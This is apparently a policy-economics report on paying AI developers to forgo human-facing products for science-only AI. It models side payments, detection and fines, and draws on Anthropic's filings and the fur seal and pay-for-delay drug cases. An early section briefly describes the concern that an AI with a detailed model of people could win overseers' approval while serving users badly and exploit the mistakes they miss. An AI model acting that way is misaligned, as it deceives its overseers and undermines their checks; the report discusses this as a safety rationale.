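# Paying AI developers to stay out of the market for AI that serves people

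## How paying a company to stay out of a market works

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, have proposed that developers build advanced AI only for science and engineering. Such a system, called science-only AI in this report, might predict how proteins fold or prove theorems, and its developer would sell no product that models people or converses with them. Human-facing AI means products whose value comes from dealing with people, such as assistants, companions, tutors, advisers and office agents. Most of the industry's revenue appears to come from human-facing AI, so a developer that stays out of that market gives up a lot of revenue and could earn a lot by entering while its rivals stay out. A restraint agreement, in which developers or states agree to forgo a product or market they could profitably enter, may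 therefore need a payment to keep its members from breaking it.

### The case for AI that knows little about people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its builders try it on made-up cities and the designs look good. If the system has learned nothing about what people find convincing, a design that looks good is probably good. If it has learned a detailed model of human approval, the builders' approval is weaker evidence and no longer an independent audit, because the system may have found a design that pleases them but serves passengers badly. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a faulty system with a good psychological model of its overseers can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. *HumanLLM* (2026), a project that trains language models to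 reproduce human biases and social pressures, warns that such a model has "heightened capacity for social engineering".

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a training plan along these lines, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect what a model computes, to check that it reasons only about those problems. Hubinger says this confinement could "massively limit the applicability" of the system. He also thinks that protein folding or nanotechnology might earn more than any other use of advanced AI, in which case developers would need little persuading. The plan also has a safety drawback, because a model with no knowledge of people cannot help researchers align later systems with human wishes, while its discoveries could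 make those systems easier to build.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede much the same weakness. Somebody has to turn each useful task into a specification that leaves people out, and modelling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks. They and Hubinger treat this as a problem of competitiveness and propose no way to replace the lost income.

Science-only AI differs from the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI is designed to estimate probabilities, without goals or the ability to act. It could still answer the public's questions, and it presumably needs some understanding of people who lie, because it has to separate what is true from what people claim.

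### Terms

A side payment is money, equity, goods or technology given to a party in return for its restraint. The participation constraint requires that a party do at least as well inside the agreement as with no agreement. Economists also call this individual rationality. *Market Design for AI* (2026), which designs a market where an AI firm pays human creators through an intermediary, defines it as nobody ending up worse off than under their outside option. The compliance constraint requires that a party inside the agreement do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it. Here, a scheme that meets both constraints is called incentive-compatible, though many economists use that term only for the condition on behaviour.

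It is easy to satisfy one constraint, participation or compliance, and forget the other. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have to enforce both. Side payments can help with both. According to *Financial Transfers*, a study of climate bargaining, many countries would not join an efficient climate agreement without transfers. Transfers also relax the compliance constraint for recipients that gain little from low emissions or pay a lot to achieve them.

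The size of the payment needed depends on what the company gives up. The opportunity cost is the profit it loses by staying out of the market. The incremental cost is the extra cost of switching to a substitute, which is usually far smaller because, for example, a refrigerator maker that changes its coolant can still sell refrigerators. A chatbot company that switches to protein design loses its customers, so the relevant measure for science-only AI is the opportunity cost.

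A hold-out is a party that refuses to join, or threatens to enter the market, to get more money. Leakage is an increase in supply by outsiders that undoes the members' restraint.

### Three firms

Suppose three firms compete to sell human-facing AI and each earns $20 billion a year. Each could earn $2 billion a year from science-only AI instead. A firm alone in the human-facing market would earn $45 billion a year. These figures are imaginary.

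A government offers each of three firms a yearly payment T to leave the market, but cancels the whole deal if any firm refuses. A firm that refuses keeps earning 20 a year, while one that accepts gets 2 + T. Accepting is worthwhile if 2 + T ≥ 20, so T must be at least 18, which is the firm's opportunity cost of leaving. At 18 each, paying all three firms costs 54 a year.

Each firm that leaves makes the market more tempting for the others. Suppose all three have joined and two have closed their human-facing products. The third firm still gets 2 + T if it keeps the deal. If it breaks the deal, it loses the government payment but earns 45 because it has no competitors. It therefore keeps the deal only if 2 + T ≥ 45, so T must be at least 43, more than double what the firm earned before anyone proposed an agreement. Three such payments cost 129 a year, for an industry that earned 60 in open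 competition.

The cancellation clause keeps down the price of getting each firm to join. Without it, a firm could refuse, watch its two rivals leave and earn 45, so it would ask for 43 to sign. The clause works only if the government is willing to cancel the deal, and a government with two signatures will be tempted to go ahead and bargain with the third firm later. Leakage is a worse problem. If a fourth company enters after the three have left, the government has spent its money and the public still has human-facing AI.

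The general form of the problem is in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The three, all then at OpenAI, argue that competition can push AI companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like, because each fears falling behind. Among the costs of responsible development they count the revenue a company loses by not building certain lucrative systems, and their example is a refusal to build a kind of facial recognition that may undermine civil liberties. In their two-player game a company either cooperates or defects. Let a be its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. If it gives the other company a probability p of cooperating, it should cooperate when

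p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

If we treat a firm's two rivals as a single player, the example without any payment has a = 2, b = 2, c = 45 and d = 20. The left side is always 2 and the right side is at least 20, so no amount of trust helps. Askell and colleagues had in mind a situation where every company would prefer that all of them were careful (a > d) and the difficulty is relying on the others. In this example, all three firms lose money by leaving the human-facing market, even if they all leave. Askell and colleagues note that redistribution can make cooperation work when cooperation creates more total value but leaves one side worse off. Here, cooperation would cut the firms' joint income from 60 to 6, so the money has to come from outside.

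How a payment of 25 changes the game depends on its terms. If the government pays only while every firm stays out, each firm gets 27 when all stay out, 20 when all sell, 45 when it alone sells, and 2 when it stays out while the others sell. This is the classic prisoner's dilemma, because all the firms prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition, but each gains by selling. If the government pays each firm for staying out whatever the others do, a firm that expects its rivals to sell will take the 27, and a firm that expects them to stay out will sell. It switches to selling once it puts the chance of their staying out above 28 percent. A firm that trusts its rivals to keep the agreement is then more likely to break it, a possibility that Askell and colleagues mention in their notes under the name of anti-coordination games.

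All of this assumes that firms care only about profit. Askell and colleagues assume the same for much of their analysis, though they don't find it plausible and warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can make it true. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, chose to give away AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, and Stanford's business school reports that he worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories (Stanford GSB, 2026). A company whose leaders feel that way might leave the market for less than 18, but it would be unwise to budget on that, since shareholders and rivals also influence the decision.

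### Detection and penalties

The figure of 43 rests on a government that always notices cheating and can do nothing about it except stop paying. Let q be the probability that inspectors catch a firm that sells human-facing products during the year. A cheat they catch keeps the year's profit, loses the payment T and pays a fine F. A cheat they miss keeps both the profit and the payment. On average cheating brings 45 + (1 − q)T − qF, and honesty brings 2 + T. Honesty does at least as well when

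T ≥ (45 − 2)/q − F.

With q = 0.9 and F = 20, the payment falls to about 28.

The condition is equivalent to q(T + F) ≥ 43. A firm that cheats risks losing T + F, and the expected loss must be at least as large as the gain of 43. Because only the sum of T and F matters, an extra dollar of fine deters as much as an extra dollar of payment, and the government can substitute one for the other. However, the government pays T to every honest firm every year, while nobody pays F as long as the firms comply. The table gives the yearly payment per firm that satisfies both constraints.

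| Chance of catching a cheat (q) | No fine | Fine of 20 | Fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 43 | 23 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 28 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 66 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 430 | 410 | 390 |

No entry is below 18, because a fine for breaking the agreement gives firms no reason to sign it. Fines can even make signing less attractive. If inspectors wrongly convict an honest firm one year in twenty, a fine of 40 raises the payment needed to get a firm to sign from 18 to about 21.

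In principle, a large enough fine makes up for poor detection. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* recounts Gary Becker's 1968 point that the cheapest way to deter a crime is to combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment. In the example, with q at 0.1 and the payment at 18, the fine would have to be 412, more than twenty years of a firm's present profit. A firm that size would go bankrupt before it paid. One remedy is to collect the fine beforehand. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) studies how a government can set officials' wages to deter them from taking bribes, given the size of the bribe and the chance of catching them, and recover the expense through entrance fees. A developer could likewise deposit a bond on joining. With q at 0.9, a bond of 30 brings the payment down to 18.

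At the other extreme, the required payment grows without limit as q approaches zero, because a firm that nobody watches collects the payment and sells anyway. States face the same problem when they try to agree on a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that both prefer a joint pause in AI development to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

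The speed of detection matters as well as its certainty. If inspectors always catch a cheat after three months and shut down its sales, the gain from cheating falls from 43 to about 11, so a payment of 18 is enough without any fine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that states have less to gain from being the first to break an agreement when the other side can detect the breach and respond at once.

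The prospect of losing future payments can also deter cheating. Suppose that cheating ends the agreement for good, that inspectors always catch it, and that a firm values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. One year at 45 followed by competition at 20 is then worth as much as a steady 22.5, so a payment of 20.5 is enough. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) relies on a similar threat, in which laboratories deal honestly with a fee-charging intermediary because it can shut them out of profitable deals later. But this result depends on the cheat's rivals returning and competing its profit back down to 20. Askell and colleagues observe that first movers can lock in users through switching costs and take up scarce talent and hardware. If a year alone in the market secures 45 a year permanently, the required payment goes back to 43.

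### Terms of the bargain

Any real scheme has to settle who pays. The firms that keep selling can do it through a revenue pool, sharing their proceeds with the firms that have stopped. With the numbers above, a pool fails because a single remaining seller earns 45, owes its two former rivals 18 each and keeps 9, less than half its old profit. It would need to earn 56 to match that profit. The payer is therefore more likely to be a government, a group of states or a donor, and how reliable the payments are depends on where the money comes from. A fund that already holds cash can pay next year, but a parliament can cut a yearly budget, and a promised share of future profits pays only if the profits arrive. Public buyers can also use delinked payments, which go to a producer regardless of how much it sells.

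The payer also needs to be able to check that the company is complying. It can find out fairly easily whether a company sells a chatbot, but it is much harder to tell whether the company's model understands people. Developers have trained most current systems on human writing, which Kumar and Garrabrant consider far more likely to produce models of people than training in a computer-generated world. A ban on products is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on knowledge of people, but it gives up part of the safety benefit, because a model that is never sold to customers can still learn how to mislead its overseers.

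Either side might break the agreement. The firm might cheat, and the payer might cut the payment, T, once the firm has dismissed its sales staff and lost its users. If returning to the market would now bring the firm only 12 instead of 20, the payer can cut T from 18 to 10 and the firm will still stay out. A firm that expects this will ask for its money in advance, but that removes the threat of losing T, which was half of what kept the firm from cheating. An escrow account, where a third party holds the money until inspectors report, protects both sides as long as both trust the inspectors.

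## What AI that serves people earns, and what science-only AI could earn

A payer has to compare any offer with what developers earn from AI that serves people. Until October 2026, outsiders knew those earnings mostly from company announcements and leaks. That month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Form S-1, the registration statement that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI, its main rival and the maker of ChatGPT, has not made such a filing public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, OpenAI filed confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026.

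### Revenue, and who reports it

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports figures from an amended filing of 2 November, which added the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was $16.96 billion in that quarter and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year. Four times the third-quarter figure is about $68 billion a year, but revenue over the twelve months to September was only about $35 billion because the company was much smaller at the start of that period.

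An independent auditor must examine the annual accounts in such a filing, but usually checks the later quarters less thoroughly. The 2025 figure is therefore the most reliable. The 2026 figures are the company's own, though it is legally liable if they mislead investors.

AI companies more often quote a run rate, which typically multiplies the latest month's revenue by twelve. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The accounts later showed second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year, which is fairly close to that estimate.

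There is no such check for OpenAI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), a secondhand account on a Chinese news site, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion and its run rate at $25 billion in February 2026 and more than $40 billion in August. If growth continued at that pace, the run rate would have reached about $55 billion by December, but this extrapolates from two weakly sourced numbers.

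The two companies' figures may not be comparable either. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic books these sales gross, counting the full payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. Futurum Group warns that this inflates Anthropic's headline figures relative to those of companies that report revenue net of such fees. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three cloud companies. It also reports that fees to Anthropic's sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year, an increase equal to about a sixth of the half-year's revenue.

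Other sellers' AI revenue is harder to measure. Google does not sell its models as a separate business, and its cloud division's second-quarter revenue of nearly $25 billion includes much besides AI. 凤凰网 puts annualized revenue at $4 billion for ByteDance's language-model business, about $5.2 billion for Alibaba Cloud's AI products, and less than $500 million for DeepSeek. These Chinese companies' revenues are small compared with Anthropic's, but they could grow if a scheme paid only the leading American developers and customers switched to the Chinese companies.

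### Coding agents and the boundary

Anthropic earned $13.06 billion from usage charges and $3.22 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Subscriptions include company plans as well as individual ones, so consumers supply less than a fifth of revenue. By contrast, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70 percent of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and has since expanded into office agents and coding.

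Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models to write software, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Its coding agent, Claude Code, plans, writes and tests programs at a user's request. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. That figure excludes what other companies pay to use Claude in their own coding tools through its programming interface. 华尔街见闻 reports that business users who don't use Claude Code spent an average of under $75 a month in the third quarter, while the top 5 percent of Claude Code users spent about twenty times as much.

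Two large studies measure how people use AI, but not how much revenue each use brings in. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations from OpenAI's consumer plans. By June 2025, about 73 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations, and programming about 4 percent. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 covered a million conversations with the Claude app and a million exchanges through the programming interface. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of the app conversations and 44 percent of the programming interface exchanges. Scientific tasks made up about 7 percent of the app conversations. Both studies are more than a year old, and OpenAI's excludes business plans.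 Both also count a quick question the same as an expensive coding request, so coding's share of revenue is presumably higher than its share of use.

Coding agents are the hard case for a restraint agreement. They take instructions in ordinary language, guess what loosely worded requests mean and explain themselves to the user, but their output is technical. An agreement that defined human-facing AI narrowly would still allow them, while one that covered anything that converses with its user would rule them out.

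The table applies both boundaries to Anthropic's third-quarter pace and OpenAI's August run rate. It assumes coding brings in half of Anthropic's revenue and a fifth of OpenAI's. Both shares are guesses, and changing Anthropic's coding share by ten percentage points moves the narrow total by about $7 billion.

| Yearly pace, $ billion | Human-facing, narrow boundary | Coding | Human-facing, wide boundary |
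|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Both | 66 | 42 | 108 |

Developers would give up about $40 billion less revenue a year under the narrow boundary, but the case for science-only AI supports the wide one, because a coding agent that can work out what a hurried programmer meant has learned a lot about how people think. A developer could in principle sell an agent that accepts only formal specifications and returns code that passes tests, but it would probably sell for much less, since few customers can write such a specification.

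The narrow boundary would also be hard to enforce because the products are merging. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes Claude Cowork, an office agent that reads files, operates applications and hides the underlying code from the user. In September 2026, Anthropic began combining it with its chat assistant. If the agreement exempted coding agents, a company could relabel much of its office software as a coding agent.

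### What science pays

Drug discovery is the best-known business of AI for science, and most of the money in its announcements is conditional. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million up front and Novartis $37.5 million, together less than 3 percent of the potential total. The two drug makers promised up to $2.9 billion more if the work passes agreed milestones, which depends on candidate drugs surviving years of tests. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market.

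Booked revenue is even smaller. Recursion, which uses AI to search for drugs, reported revenue of about $59 million for 2024. Schrödinger, which sells software for simulating molecules and develops some drugs itself, reported about $207 million. Much of its software is based on conventional physics.

Chip design and engineering simulation are larger, established markets. Synopsys and Cadence, the leading sellers of chip-design software, took in about $6.1 billion and $4.6 billion in 2024, and the simulation company Ansys took in about $2.5 billion. A science-only AI that won all their customers would earn about $13 billion a year, less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. It might also enlarge the market by designing chips that engineers can't design now.

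Science-only AI has even less to charge for in materials science and in mathematics, where nobody can patent a theorem. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and it gave researchers the roughly 380,000 most stable ones for free.

These results may still be worth a great deal to society. A chatbot company can charge each user every month and cut off anyone who stops paying, whereas anyone who reads about a discovery can use it unless a patent prevents it, and patents expire. In drug development, the prediction is also an early and fairly cheap step. The company that runs the clinical trials bears most of the cost and will expect most of the income. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States captured only about 2 percent of the value their innovations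 created between 1948 and 2001, while buyers and competitors got the rest.

Hubinger's hope that science might pay better than anything else has some basis. Drug makers sell more than a trillion dollars' worth of medicines a year, and a developer that owned successful drugs, instead of selling predictions to drug makers, could earn tens of billions. That income would reduce the payment it needed dollar for dollar. But a drug discovered in 2027 would probably not reach pharmacies until the late 2030s, and until then the payer would have to cover nearly all of the developer's loss.

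### From revenue to the size of a payment

Neither revenue nor reported profit measures what a developer would give up. Revenue is too high, because a company that stops serving customers also stops paying to serve them. Operating profit is too low. Anthropic made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, so on that measure it would have nothing to lose by leaving. (Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months is no better guide. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* attributes $94.3 billion of non-cash charges to notes and other instruments whose value rose mainly because the company's did.)

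The profit is low because Anthropic spends the income from today's products on building the next ones. Tom's Hardware estimates that less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and that the company kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At the third-quarter pace, that would be about $45 billion a year. Gross booking does not distort this figure, because partner fees have already been deducted. For a developer that goes on training models for science, the figure is a better estimate of the opportunity cost than profit is, since the developer would lose this income and save little on research. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing capacity in the third quarter.

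Anthropic has also committed to buying about $895.4 billion of computing power, according to the Tribune. Half of that falls due before December 2030, which comes to more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic can leave some of these contracts easily, such as one with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI that it can end on 90 days' notice from 2027. However, it owes minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the machines. Bills that Anthropic owes either way don't affect the comparison between signing and refusing, but they do affect its solvency. If it gave up its customers for $45 billion a year, it would run out of cash within a few years unless it could resell the capacity or find paid scientific work for it.

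A fixed payment would quickly become outdated because revenue is growing so fast. Anthropic earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, so a payment that matched its 2025 revenue would not have covered even that quarter. Revenue then rose by 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and by 47 percent from the second to the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* considers two possibilities after this slowdown. Growth may resume, in which case the company can easily afford its computing contracts, or demand for Claude Code and the other products may be nearing saturation. The payment would be several times larger in the first case than in the second. If the scheme worked, the market would not exist, so the payer could not use later sales to find out which case was right.

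Investors have already put a price on that uncertain future, valuing Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026 (Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*). The company sold shares on 18 November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*). Trading opened the next day at $111.50 a share, which valued it at about $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

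A share price can be converted into an equivalent yearly payment. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of June, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), and received about $79 billion more from selling shares. It would keep that money if it left the market. Excluding that money, investors valued the business at roughly $1.3 trillion at the offer price. If they expect a return of 8 percent a year, a permanent payment of about $104 billion a year would be worth the same to them. At the opening price, the payment would be about $144 billion a year.

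The gap between $45 billion and $104 billion mostly reflects expected growth. The higher figure overstates the cost of leaving the human-facing market, because shareholders are also paying for what Anthropic might earn from science and, under the narrow boundary, from coding. It is also unstable. On 17 November, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78, and within two days buyers were paying half as much again. These sums are for one company, so a scheme that included OpenAI and Google would cost much more.

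Anthropic's directors have some legal room to accept a payment smaller than the shareholders' loss. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. Neither arrangement obliges the directors to accept such a payment, and most rivals' boards have no similar duty to balance these interests.

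### What users would lose

A payment to developers would not compensate the people who use their products. Those people would lose their consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. This surplus can be large for AI, since many people use chatbots for free.

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimates that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to its American users in 2024. Collis and Brynjolfsson offered American adults a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. The average user wanted about $98 to give it up. Multiplying that by twelve months and some 82 million users gives the total. Survey experiments like this are imprecise, and people who have never had to live without a product may misjudge how much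 they would miss it. The estimate also covers only one country, in a year when the models were much weaker.

Business customers get a surplus too, though its size is unknown. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now spend roughly $900. They would be unlikely to do so if Claude were worth no more to them than its price. The price of a given task is also falling. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with its predecessor, so part of the gain from better models goes to buyers.

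If a government paid developers to withdraw, taxpayers would be paying to lose something many of them use every week. Users would lose less if they could switch to a Chinese or freely downloadable model, but that would be leakage, because use would move to other models instead of ending.

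## Producers who paid rivals to stop: fur seals and generic drugs

Besides taxpayers, producers that stay in business can pay competitors to stop, as they have in two industries. From 1911, the United States, Russia and Japan paid rivals in sealskins, and makers of patented drugs have paid cash to delay cheaper copies. In both cases, the payers could afford it because the market was more profitable when their rivals held back.

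### Hunting seals on land and at sea

Northern fur seals spend most of the year in the open Pacific and come ashore in summer to breed, nearly all of them on a few islands. The United States owned the largest breeding grounds, on the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea. Russia owned the Commander Islands off Kamchatka, and Japan took Robben Island, off Sakhalin, after its war with Russia in 1905.

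On land, hunters could choose which animals to kill. One bull mates with dozens of females, so most young males never breed, and killing some of them hardly affects the number of pups born the next year. Hunting at sea, called pelagic sealing, could kill several seals for each skin brought to market. Crews could rarely tell males from females, and many of the seals they shot were pregnant or had a pup on shore that then starved. Other seals sank before the crew could reach them, or escaped with wounds.

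Pelagic sealing was still profitable, and crews had no reason to hold back because they had no claim on next year's pups and another ship might take any seals they left alive. Most crews came from Canada, and later from Japan. The United States seized some Canadian ships, but in 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris ruled that the United States had no jurisdiction over seals on the high seas. The tribunal also set a closed season and a protected zone of 60 miles around the Pribilofs, but these rules bound only American and British subjects. This led to a clear case of leakage after 1900, as growing numbers of Japanese crews came to hunt legally inside the zone. *North Pacific Sealing Convention*, an editorial from the time of the 1911 treaty, credits the American government with pressing the other powers for a joint solution.

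Baker, Wilke and Baltzo report in *The Northern Fur Seal* that fur seal numbers reached their lowest level, about 216,000, in 1911. They blame Russian and American mismanagement as well as pelagic sealing.

### Shares in the harvest

In July 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. It banned hunting fur seals at sea in the North Pacific above the thirtieth parallel. In return, the countries that owned the seals' breeding islands gave the others part of each year's catch on land. Canada and Japan each received 15 percent of the catch from the American and Russian herds. Japan, which hunted at sea but also owned an island, gave 10 percent of its own catch to each of the other three, so the 15 percent figure in many accounts doesn't apply to the Japanese herd.

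| Percent of skins taken on | United States | Canada | Japan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American islands | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Russian islands | 0 | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Japanese islands | 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The shares were set by value as well as number, so an owner could not hand over only its worst skins. To make up for giving away 30 percent of its catch on land, the United States needed that catch to be worth at least 43 percent more than it would have been without the treaty. A recovering herd could provide that increase, but not immediately.

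While Britain and Japan waited for their shares, the United States advanced them $200,000 each. It would recover the money by keeping skins from those shares, valued at London prices. It also guaranteed each country at least 1,000 skins a year, which was more than 15 percent of the American catch whenever that catch fell below about 6,700. If the United States stopped commercial killing, it instead owed each country $10,000 a year, which it could later recover in skins with 4 percent interest. In 1912 Congress stopped commercial killing on the Pribilofs for five years. All these payments could lapse if the American herd fell below 100,000.

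A payer that controls the harvest can cut its partners' income by harvesting less. The annual $10,000 gave Britain and Japan some protection against this. For the smaller herds, the convention required Russia and Japan to kill at least 5 percent of their seals each year during the convention's last ten years, unless that would take too many of the young males. Such a minimum is rare in conservation treaties, but without it the shares might have been worth nothing.

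The advance weakened the threat of losing future payments, since Britain and Japan could expect few extra skins while the United States was recovering its loan. Other rules had to deter cheating in the meantime. Any member's navy could seize a ship caught sealing at sea outside another member's territorial waters, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members closed their ports to sealing ships and banned imports of skins from the protected herds unless an official mark showed that they came from a lawful catch on land. A crew that evaded the patrols, or one from a country that had never signed, would therefore have had to find buyers outside the four member countries. Only indigenous people could hunt at sea, and they had to use canoes, carry no firearms and not work for anyone else.

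### Why the treaty held for thirty years

Scott Barrett, whose work on enforcing climate treaties appeared earlier, analysed the seal agreement in *International environmental agreements reconsidered* (1995), for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In his account, the ban on pelagic sealing turned an open-access resource into one with owners. Russia and the United States could expect to harvest next year any animal they spared this year, so they had reason to manage their herds well. The shares of skins made it worthwhile for Canada and Japan to join, and inspection at sea made cheating risky.

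The last part of his explanation is the threat of collapse. Each country was better off inside the treaty than without it, so each had a strong reason to comply rather than risk a return to the wasteful hunt. The clause he relies on, which let any member end the agreement nine months later if one country cheated and the members could not agree on a remedy, comes from the successor treaty of 1957. Members of the 1911 treaty had to give a year's notice, and could not do so until fourteen years had passed. The threat was still much the same, because if Japan had gone back to sealing at sea on a large scale, the others would have had little reason to keep handing over skins or to hold back their own crews.

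Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when members must enforce an agreement themselves, side payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation it can sustain. The payments settle how to divide the gains, but the members still need a punishment they would be willing to carry out, and punishing a cheat usually hurts those who do it. In Barrett's theory, finding such a punishment is harder with more than two countries, because they can renegotiate instead of carrying out the threat. It is also often hardest when cooperation would bring the largest gains, because only a severe penalty can then deter free riders. The seal treaty had four parties and covered one product, and the penalty for breaking it was a return to conditions they all knew.

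The herd recovered quickly. Herrington, in *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources*, reports that it had roughly doubled by 1916, and it numbered well over a million in the 1930s. Some of the early growth must have come from the five-year American halt to killing on land, which went further than the treaty required.

Japan ended the agreement. In a note of 23 October 1940, which the American ambassador sent to Washington in translation (Grew 1940), it offered a new treaty that would let countries hunt at sea, end the sharing of skins, and set a target size of 850,000 for the herds. According to Herrington, Japan argued that the seals no longer needed protection and were doing increasing damage to its fisheries. The convention expired a year later, six weeks before Japan and the United States went to war.

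The approaching war may not have been the only reason for this. Grew considered whether Japan might be retaliating because the United States had ended their commercial treaty, but he also pointed out that Japan had asked for the same changes for many years. He doubted that Japan's sealers would make large profits, since American import rules would probably keep their skins out of the American market. Even so, the Japanese press reported that Nagasaki was preparing a sealing fleet.

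The treaty's success may have weakened Japan's incentive to stay in it. With a large herd, Japan could hunt at sea for years before seal numbers collapsed, so the penalty Barrett describes would come later. More seals also ate more fish, and Japan's share of the skins did nothing to compensate its fishermen. By 1940, the payment that had persuaded Japan to join in 1911 was no longer enough to keep it in the treaty.

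Canada, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union banned commercial pelagic sealing again in the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* of 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union again paid Canada and Japan in skins. The convention also allowed the four countries a research catch at sea, normally of no more than 4,700 seals a year combined.

### Paying generic drug makers to wait

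A generic drug is a copy of a branded one, sold at a much lower price. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a generic before the brand's patent expires can claim that the patent is invalid or doesn't cover its version. The patent owner then usually sues. In an ordinary settlement the defendant pays the plaintiff, but in a reverse payment the patent owner pays the company it is suing, and that company agrees to stay out of the market until a certain date.

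Let M be the brand's yearly profit while it is the only seller. If the generic enters, the brand earns B and the generic earns G. The brand will pay up to M − B to keep the generic out, and the generic will accept anything above G. They can strike a deal whenever

M > B + G,

in other words, whenever one seller earns more than two competitors earn together.

Drugs pass this test easily. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a staff study called *Pay-for-Delay* in 2010. In the mature markets it describes, generics take about 90 percent of sales by volume at prices about 85 percent below the brand's old price. Suppose a brand earns 100 a year before generics enter, production costs almost nothing, and the brand keeps its old price. After they enter, the brand earns 10 and the generics earn 13.5 between them. Any yearly payment between 13.5 and 90 to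 stay out therefore makes both sides better off. Their combined gain is 76.5, which is the amount patients and insurers would have saved if the generics had entered.

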